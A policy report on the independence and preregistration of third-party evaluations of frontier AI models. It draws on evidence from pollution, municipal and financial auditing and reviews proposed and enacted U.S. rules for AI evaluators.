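*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for what developers' model reports should include about tests of chemical and biological abilities. Developers should state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, how many tokens the model could use, and how long staff had to consider the results before release. Under the item on preregistration, they should also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they had recorded this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, this item would let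 a developer get full credit by admitting that it had recorded nothing.

Current reporting falls well short of these standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results, mostly from general benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published results omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

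### What happened in a preregistered study

The best example of a preregistered AI evaluation is a laboratory study from the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone and the rest to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus.

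The primary endpoint in the registered plan was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the study found no benefit from AI on its main measure.

Hong and colleagues made two important changes after registering. They switched to a different statistical test because so few people had succeeded, and they cut the amount of virus needed to pass one task to a fifth of the original. They did both before they knew who was in which group, and disclosed them in the paper. The new test couldn't have hidden a benefit from AI, because the AI group had the lower success rate.

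They also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and labelled it post hoc. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Readers can tell from the label that 1.4 was not the planned result, and a developer can't present the planned result as the only one.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, was one of three funders of the study by Hong and colleagues. It and one other funder each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues declared no competing interests, but they reported the funding and the board seats, and said that the funders had no authority over the design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists undisclosed financial interests as a threat to such studies. The funding here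 was easy to find, but a reader who checked only the competing-interests declaration would have missed it.

Preregistration couldn't make the study's result precise. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, but the tasks turned out to be much harder, so the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

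This study shows that researchers can preregister a complicated safety evaluation and report honestly against the plan. It can't show whether preregistering changed what they reported, and nobody appears to have compared preregistered AI evaluations with similar unregistered ones. The models tested were also already on sale, and there seems to be no public example of an evaluator registering a commissioned test of an unreleased model.

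### A sample registry entry

The invented entry below describes a commissioned test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The last column gives the problem each field would help outsiders notice.

| Field | Sample entry | What it would help expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model X, build 0412, safeguards off; the developer plans to release this build with safeguards on | Testing an early or heavily guarded version |
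| Question | Can the model take over a simulated company network without human help? | A switched endpoint |
| Threshold | Below the level of concern if it succeeds in at most 1 of 60 runs | A threshold that moved after the results |
| Scoring | Cheating counts as failure; the report also gives the result with cheating counted as success | A scoring rule chosen for its result |
| Attempts and stopping rule | 60 runs, with no early stop; if fewer finish, the result is "insufficient evidence" | Too few attempts, or stopping at a favourable moment |
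| Elicitation budget | Up to 50 million tokens per run; two staff spend 15 working days improving the model's tools | A budget too small to bring out the ability |
| Developer's earlier results | No successes in 20 internal runs | A question to which the developer already knew the answer |
| Payer and other ties | The developer pays $300,000, which is 10% of the evaluator's yearly income; no other business | Hidden funding and dependence on one customer |
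| Publication rights | The developer has ten days to comment and may redact security details, but can't block the report | A hidden veto |
| Reporting date | 30 June 2027, whether or not the developer releases the model | An evaluation that never appears |

The threshold and the number of attempts have to fit together. Suppose the model's true success rate is 10% and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no more than one success in 60 runs is:

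0.9⁶⁰ + 60 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁹ ≈ 0.014

A model that succeeds 10% of the time would therefore pass this test about 1.4% of the time. If the evaluator still allowed one success but ran only ten attempts, the same model would pass about 74% of the time. Anyone with the registry entry could calculate this before the test began.

Developers would probably resist the registry field on publication rights more than any other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers, and none committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. An entry could still record that a developer can veto publication, as long as the contract allowed the evaluator to reveal it.

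### Answering the practical objections

Red teamers can't list their attacks in advance because they follow up whatever looks promising, but they can register how much effort they will make and what they will count as a success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends recording the kinds of harm, the failure rate that the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the criteria for a decision. A registry entry might commit six testers to 40 hours each, with no early stop. It should also describe their experience, because 240 hours from beginners is a much weaker test than 240 hours from skilled attackers.

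Marking unplanned findings as exploratory is sensible, but readers shouldn't discount them as they would in a drug trial. An unplanned success in a drug trial usually suits the sponsor, whereas an unplanned discovery in a safety test is usually bad news for the developer, who would benefit if readers ignored it because it wasn't registered. A single attack that reliably gets past the safeguards also proves that they can fail, whether or not the tester planned to try it.

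Test questions have to stay secret, because a developer could train its model on them. An evaluator could register its questions without revealing them by filing a sealed entry. It would run the file of questions through a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short code, and publish only the code. Changing one word of the file would change the code, so anyone who later saw the file could check that it was the original. However, an evaluator could file ten sealed entries and open only the one that matched its results, so the registry would need to count sealed entries and require evaluators to open each one by a fixed date. An evaluator that wanted to reuse its questions could reveal them to a government institute instead of the public.

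Models can also change during testing. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed the prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts in a system that records every edit, then used software that checked the model's identifier after each response and stopped the test if it had changed. This check works only if the developer gives an altered model a new identifier. When a developer announces an update, the evaluator can add a dated amendment to the preregistration and repeat the most important runs.

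Evaluators can register a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its methods on 14 existing models, then registered the final plan and rules for which future models would qualify on 25 March 2026. It later ran the plan on six models released after that date, so the plan couldn't have been adjusted to suit their answers.

This approach also helps with short release schedules. An evaluator with one week of access has little time for paperwork but can do most of the planning beforehand, as AISI does. An evaluator that reuses the same tests could file a standing plan and add a page for each model. Developers may worry that a public entry would reveal a coming launch. AISI already uses code names for companies and individual tests, and a registry could do the same until the release.

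Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. Kalkar and colleagues would give the complete report to the developer and an oversight body, and tell the public what the test covered, its overall result and its limitations. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent third party and include a statement from that party in the model report. A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, raises the concern that if a registry omits hazardous research, a novice might use the gaps to work out where to look. The post also suggests that this argument may be too broad, since it would count against any clear map of the research. Listing tests under broad headings such as "biology" would reveal less.

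If developers rejected all of this, evaluators could still publish the number of evaluations they had begun, broken down by year, broad subject and whether a report had appeared. This would show how many reports were missing, which nobody outside can work out now, though not what those reports contained. It would also reveal very little about any model.

### What a registry could not fix

A developer can register a weak question and then answer it honestly. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a 2023 example involving social media posts. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be nearly 100% accurate, because so few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could preregister either question, but the first makes the model look far better than it is.

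A developer could do something similar with a test for dangerous capabilities. The test might check whether a model can write complete instructions for a weapon in one reply, when the real worry is that the model could coach someone through building one over several weeks. If the registry entry were public before the test, outside experts could point this out, but the developer could ignore them and might even cite the registration as a sign of rigour.

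The developer can also try a test privately before commissioning it. The evaluator would then register its plan before running the test, but the developer would already know how its model had done. The sample entry includes a question about earlier internal results for this reason, but an outsider would have trouble checking the answer. The registry would depend on developers and evaluators to report honestly, and the late entries and missing results in medical registries suggest that some wouldn't without enforcement.

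Registration also leaves the developer free to choose the evaluator, limit its access and decide whether to hire it again. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends preregistration but concludes that no reform of methods resolves the conflict of interest, and that resolving it requires independent evaluation.

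## Do inspectors report more accurately when the inspected company does not choose or pay them?

Inspectors did report more accurately in the best experiment on the question so far (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their measurements. They found that this cut false reports of compliance with the legal limits by about 80%. Because they made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much choice or payment mattered on its own. The evidence from credit ratings, company accounts and aviation is weaker.

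### How factories normally bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have an annual environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send its report to both the factory and the state regulator.

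The court that set up this system included safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and an audit firm couldn't work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and judging by the prices, many did. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

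Engineers from independent colleges repeated the auditors' measurements at some of these factories. The auditors had reported 93% of airborne particle readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found only 41% were. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Honest errors would have scattered on both sides of the limit, so many auditors were probably inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The auditors also failed to report that some factories were very clean, perhaps because writing down a passing number cost less than measuring one.

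### What the researchers changed

For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new audit terms and left the other 240 under the ordinary system. The researchers picked an auditor at random for each factory on the new terms and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit. Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings. The auditors knew about the rechecks, but in the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy.

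In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The table shows the results at the end of the second year for all pollutants, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| | Readings within the limit, according to engineers | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Gap |
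|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid its auditor | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| New terms | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

The gap fell by 81%, from 28.8 to 5.4. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new terms. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the drop.

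About six months after the last audits, the factories on the new terms were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

However, the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator mainly punished the worst offenders. It threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was below 1.5 times the limit. More accurate audits therefore mainly changed factories' behavior where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

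### Which change made the difference?

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If a central fund pays whichever auditor the factory picks, the factory can still pick a lenient one. An auditor nobody checks can keep a higher fee without doing more work, and one assigned at random but paid too little may still skip measurements. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it because there were too few factories to try each change separately.

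Auditors on the new terms reported more pollution from the start, before their pay depended on accuracy. When accuracy pay began, the pollution they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the ordinary system. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, though something else might have changed at the same time. Rechecks may also work on their own, though the evidence is tentative. Auditors under the ordinary system became more accurate after engineers had rechecked one of their factories.

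A laboratory experiment on supplier audits separates choice from payment. Pensamiento and Valdés, in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, had some participants play suppliers and others play auditors. The auditors saw imperfect clues about whether a supplier behaved responsibly, and then filed a favourable or unfavourable report. Pensamiento and Valdés's online appendix gives the results of two studies:

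| Supplier's role | Favourable reports, first study | Favourable reports, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid the auditor | 74% | 69% |
| Only paid the auditor | 60% | 64% |
| Neither | 64% | 62% |

Payment alone didn't make the auditors more lenient. The overall differences in the second study could be due to chance. But when the clues pointed to bad behaviour, auditors whom the supplier had chosen and paid gave a favourable report 42% of the time, compared with about 20% for the others.

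These results don't show that fees are harmless. The fee was fixed and the researchers matched auditors with suppliers at random, so an auditor in the payment-only group couldn't win more work by pleasing the supplier. The experiment therefore tested whether a fee makes people grateful, not whether they fear losing the next one. The participants were also about 20 years old on average, with no professional reputation to protect. No group had auditors whom the supplier chose but didn't pay, which is roughly METR's position when a developer invites it to test a model.

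Gujarat has since adopted a similar system across the state. Software has assigned auditors at random since 2015, and factories pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave the fees to later guidelines. The adoption of these policies doesn't show that they work as well on a large scale as random assignment did in a two-year experiment.

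### Two findings about one Italian reform

Italy provides a larger test of taking away the choice of auditor. Mayors used to choose the professionals who audited their towns' budgets. From 2012, a random draw replaced the mayor's choice as each auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that hadn't yet switched.

Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% got a second term. Afterwards, both figures fell to about 1% or lower. Vannutelli found that towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected more property tax. The effect was larger in towns where the last auditor chosen by the mayor was in a first term and could still be reappointed. This suggests that the prospect of reappointment had made some auditors more lenient.

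*Auditors conflict of interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020) studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses got worse. The researchers also consider this a sign of success, because stricter auditors may have stopped towns from making their finances look better than they were. They found fewer signs of manipulated figures in towns with less social capital, where most of the effect occurred.

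The two studies differ on which way the surpluses moved, and each result is consistent with independent auditors doing a better job. Without repeat measurements like those in Gujarat, it is hard to tell an improvement in a town's finances from a change in how honestly it reported them. AI testing could run into the same problem. If developers stopped choosing their evaluators and scores on dangerous abilities then rose, the testing might have become more honest or the models more capable. A second team would need to test the same version of a model to find out.

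### Credit ratings, company accounts and aircraft

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. These downgrades alone don't show that the fees distorted the ratings, because the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

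Comparisons between raters are more informative. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency, in which the staff who monitored ratings were more accurate than the more business-minded staff who had assigned them. They also cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

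The closest test of payment alone comes from bond ratings in the 1970s. Moody's was already charging the companies whose bonds it rated when Standard & Poor's began doing so in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before the switch, but that the difference disappeared afterward. This is a reason to doubt that payment is as harmless as it looked in the laboratory. Rating agencies hope for repeat business, while the student auditors could earn it through leniency only when suppliers chose them. However, Standard & Poor's decided when to switch, so other changes at the agency may have contributed to the result.

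The best-known case in company auditing is Enron, whose auditor earned more from consulting for it than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned American auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. One scandal can't show that consulting fees corrupt audits in general, and the wider evidence is mixed. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, tested whether companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors later had to correct their accounts more often. They found no consistent link for financial computer system design or internal auditing, two of the services the Act restricted. Companies that bought tax services had fewer corrections, while those that bought a mixed group of other services had more. Comparing accounts before and after 2002 can't isolate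 the ban's effect, because the Act also created a new body to inspect auditors.

Congress considered forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but didn't include this in the Act. POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie* describes the accounting industry's long opposition to the idea. IFAC, the international accountants' federation, explains why the effects of rotation are hard to measure. Auditors tend to drop clients that bend the rules, and such clients change auditors more often, so long relationships can look better even if familiarity makes auditors less strict.

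Under a stronger rule that South Korea introduced in 2019, a company chooses its own auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim found that this system was associated with better financial reporting, which they judged mainly by whether companies artificially smoothed their profits. The rule combines rotation with outside appointment, so either could explain the improvement. In Gujarat's original system, factories had to change auditors after three years but chose the replacement themselves, and false reporting was still common.

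Inspectors who work for the company they inspect may not report problems they know about, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees approve parts of the aircraft's design on its behalf. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In 2020 the US House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the flight-control software during a simulator session, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the regulator knew about this and didn't report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these representatives said they had felt undue pressure.

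The 737 MAX is a single case, and flying in the United States had become very safe while the regulator was delegating this kind of work. The closest match in AI to this arrangement is a developer's own safety staff. An embedded evaluator works in the same offices but has a different employer, which should make it easier to report bad news, as long as that employer doesn't depend heavily on the developer.

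### Bias without intent

An auditor who invents a pollution reading commits fraud, but many auditors who reach conclusions that suit their clients may believe them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way auditors gradually adopt a client's point of view without noticing. For example, an auditor might accept a slightly doubtful figure one year, then find it awkward to reject a similar one the next year because that would mean admitting an earlier mistake. People also look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike.

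The 2006 paper is theoretical, but *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by two of the same researchers and the economist George Loewenstein, describes relevant experiments. In one, participants read the same information about a company for sale and estimated its value, some playing the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. Even when asked for private estimates and offered a reward for accuracy, the seller's auditors gave values about 30% higher than the buyer's auditors did, so they had apparently convinced themselves that the company was worth more. In another experiment, professional auditors judging unclear accounting cases were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts if they imagined that the company had hired them.

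Pensamiento and Valdés, by contrast, found that auditors gave favourable reports to suppliers that had chosen them despite knowing that those suppliers were probably behaving badly, apparently to return a favour. Being chosen had not made the auditors more confident in the suppliers. Leniency can therefore be deliberate or unconscious, and the remedies differ. Fines may deter an auditor who knowingly files a false report, but they will have less effect on one who believes the report is true.

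Unconscious bias is most likely when the evidence is unclear, as it often is in AI testing. An evaluator might have to decide whether a model was cheating or had misunderstood a task, or whether a failed attack shows good safeguards or a poor attempt. A researcher who likes the developer's staff could, in good faith, resolve many such questions in the developer's favour. Fixing the scoring rules in advance would help, and so would having someone score the results without knowing which developer built the model.

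### When a good reputation pays

An auditor caught misreporting may lose the trust that makes its reports worth buying. This gives it a reason to be accurate, but only if its customers want accuracy.

In Gujarat, a few auditors apparently reported accurately even though the factories they inspected had hired them. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 auditors hired this way. On average, 15 of them reported less pollution than the engineers found, but some were much more accurate than others. The more accurate auditors seemed to earn higher fees, although with so few auditors this could be chance. Their clients also received fewer costly penalties. This is probably because relatively clean factories hired honest auditors to reassure the regulator, which knew which auditors to trust. A good reputation could therefore keep an honest auditor in business,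 but most of the market still rewarded leniency.

The suppliers in the laboratory experiment also preferred lenient auditors. When suppliers could see past reports, auditors who had reported favourably more than 80% of the time were chosen first in 65% of rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors.

Customers who want accuracy may be unable to recognise it. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, point out that US inspectors recently found deficiencies in 46% of the company audits they examined, while the board committees that oversee auditors generally believe audit quality is very high. A deficiency is a significant fault in the auditor's work and doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. But if these committees can't see such faults, they can't reward auditors for avoiding them.

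Concern for its reputation probably restrains METR more than it restrained most auditors in Gujarat, because METR needs the trust of donors and readers. But developers decide which evaluators to admit, and may prefer those known for being easy to work with. The public may also never learn that an evaluator missed a dangerous ability, particularly if nobody exploits it.

### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

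Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers decide how much to trust a result, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had participants guess the value of the coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar up close suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high.

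| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by about $4. The guessers discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the increase, so they earned less. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

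Later experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on the setting. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when people could punish a misleading adviser. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and they gave better advice. If evaluators had to publish all their ties to developers, some might turn down the ones that would look worst.

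Readers don't always use funding disclosures well. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials. The odds of a doctor being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had. The doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials about as much as weak ones.

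Expert reviewers may not discount a paper at all when they learn about its authors' conflicts of interest. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), by John, Loewenstein and colleagues, reported an experiment at a medical journal in which only some reviewers were told about these conflicts. Both groups gave the papers almost the same scores.

### How well the safeguards might transfer to AI

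The table ranks the safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they make reports more accurate. The last column is a judgement about how closely each setting resembles commissioned AI testing.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Strength | Resemblance to AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, rechecks and accuracy pay together | 81% less false reporting in Gujarat | Strong, but from one place over two years | Partial: pollution is easier to measure |
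| Someone else chooses the inspector | Supplier-audit experiment and Italian reform | Moderate: the Italian studies conflict | Fairly close, though AI has few evaluators |
| Rechecks by a second team | Auditors in Gujarat improved after a recheck | Suggestive | Close for automatically scored tests, weaker for red teaming |
| Pay for accuracy | Jump in reported pollution when it began | Suggestive: not tested separately | Weak: the right answer is often unknown |
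| Someone else pays the inspector | Bond ratings in the 1970s; no effect in the laboratory | Mixed | Fairly close |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Randomised experiments | Mixed results, mostly from artificial settings | Fairly close |
| Limits on consulting | Studies of corrected accounts | Weak and mixed | Close for firms like Accenture |
| Rotation alone | Little evidence that separates it from outside appointment | Weak | Weak: few evaluators can take over |

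Gujarat also had some advantages that AI testing lacks. The law already required factories to be audited and specified which pollutants to measure, and the reports went to a regulator that could punish the factories. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AI developers largely control who does the testing, who pays, what evaluators test and what the public sees. Assigning and paying evaluators independently would address only the first two. A randomly chosen evaluator with a week of access and no right to publish could still produce a misleadingly reassuring report.

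Randomly assigned auditors might also have less relevant expertise. Vannutelli found that Italian towns improved more when their new auditors had more expertise, which suggests a possible trade-off between an unbiased auditor and a well-informed one. AI evaluators tend to specialise, so a random draw could send a virology group to test cyber skills unless each field had its own pool. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn about a client. Longer assignments might suit embedded evaluators, who could spend much of a short project learning how the developer's systems work.

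## What rules and payment arrangements exist or are proposed for AI evaluators?

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. No other American state requires such audits. Evaluators have written a voluntary standard for themselves. Researchers have proposed several ways for someone other than the developer to choose and pay evaluators, but nobody has yet set up the funds this would need.

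### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally see its internal workings. They should have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They should also control the scope, the methods and how they present the results.

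Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators' pay shouldn't depend on their findings and that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Kalkar and colleagues cite a rule that bars people from working on an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company being tested.

Disclosing financial dependence doesn't end it, and the Forum's later open letter went further by opposing other significant business with the developer.

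AEF-1 has no legal force. The Forum recommends it as a basis for contracts, so it binds a developer only if the developer agrees to it. METR helped found the Forum, yet ten months after the standard appeared, METR was reviewing an Anthropic risk report under terms that still let Anthropic veto the text. Kalkar and colleagues were still citing version 1 in November 2026, so the Forum doesn't seem to have revised the standard.

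### Limits on shares, income and changing jobs

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a more detailed set of rules, many of them borrowed from financial auditing. The lead auditor could not hold shares directly in the developer, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. The proposal lets other team members own shares because many experts on advanced AI have shares in the companies that build it, and excluding them all would leave too few qualified people.

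Brundage and colleagues also want auditing firms to avoid depending on any one client for a large part of their income. Other professions often limit each client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but this would be hard to meet in AI. If four developers pay an evaluator equal amounts and it has no other income, each provides 25%. To bring each down to 10%, the evaluator would have to earn 60% of its income elsewhere, for example by testing AI systems for hospitals or banks. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI may need a higher limit.

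Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between developers and auditors. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year may not want to annoy it, and one who has just left a developer may be judging their own work. Since there are so few experts, Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employee work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit. They admit that the lead auditor could then be a front for the subcontractor. This is one reason they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

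Their other proposals include public registers of auditors' interests, a strict separation between auditing and consulting, and standard contracts that would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies.

Brundage and colleagues think that separating evaluators' pay from results isn't enough to remove the concern about future work and access. They list insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy as possible payers, but say there is too little evidence to choose between them. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. So far, that progress has mostly been more detailed proposals.

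Some of the people who proposed these rules could gain from them. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and an AI insurance company. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that Brundage launched a nonprofit, AVERI, alongside the paper to promote such audits. More auditing would mean more work for these organisations, though the proposed limits would also restrict how they earn money.

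### What Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had both backed it, which The Korea Times (2026) called rare for companies facing regulation. The audits apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

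The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, has only two sentences on the auditor's financial independence. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor the amount may depend on the audit's results. Kalkar and colleagues describe the auditors as "financially independent" of developers, so readers could wrongly conclude that someone else pays them.

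The Senate's text doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether joint products such as Accenture's and Anthropic's would. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, may have to decide. The audit clause also sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, requires no cooling-off period, and doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report. An Illinois auditor will therefore worry about repeat business much as today's paid evaluators do.

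Auditors will have much better access, however. The Senate's text entitles them to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the law. The developer can make auditors read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking. An auditor that loses the client also loses this right of access.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, and they seem to apply even when officials ask to see the report. It can remove information such as trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify each cut as far as it safely can. The report must disclose the audit team's conflicts of interest. The developer can't legally keep the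 whole report secret, which is an improvement on contracts that let it block publication.

The audit mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following a safety framework that the developer wrote. The auditor doesn't have to test any models, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. But the audit also covers the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably ask whether the developer's public statements had omitted an alarming result from an outside test.

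A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, those fines are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue. The embarrassment might harm a large developer more than the fine would.

### Other American laws and bills

Most of the other measures concern independent verification organisations, or IVOs, which are licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list where each stood in October 2026:

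| Measure | Status | Who must use an outside evaluator | Rule on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | The largest developers, every year from 2028 | No financial interest in each other; pay can't depend on results |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | IVOs must demonstrate independence to a state agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | AI auditors must register by 2029 |
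| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody: a voluntary pilot | The state approves up to five IVOs |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Nobody: a study of whether IVOs would be useful | None |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Nobody | Licensed IVOs must be independent of the AI industry |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models, twice a year | A federal agency licenses IVOs |
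| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large developers, twice a year | A federal department licenses IVOs |

Under California's SB 813, the state licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), and developers decide whether to hire one. Licensing can exclude evaluators that lack expertise or have obvious conflicts of interest, though it doesn't stop developers from choosing the most lenient IVO. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies also had official government status, but banks could still take their securities from one agency to another in search of a top rating.

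In Connecticut's pilot, a company that passes verification by an approved independent verification organisation (IVO) can use the result as "evidentiary support" if someone sues it. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a favourable result more valuable to them. If companies can choose their IVO, one known for passing its clients could attract the most business.

The Great American AI Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would make it hard for a developer to sue over an unwelcome report, but also for people harmed by a model to sue an IVO that carelessly approved it. Fear of such lawsuits is one reason auditors are careful.

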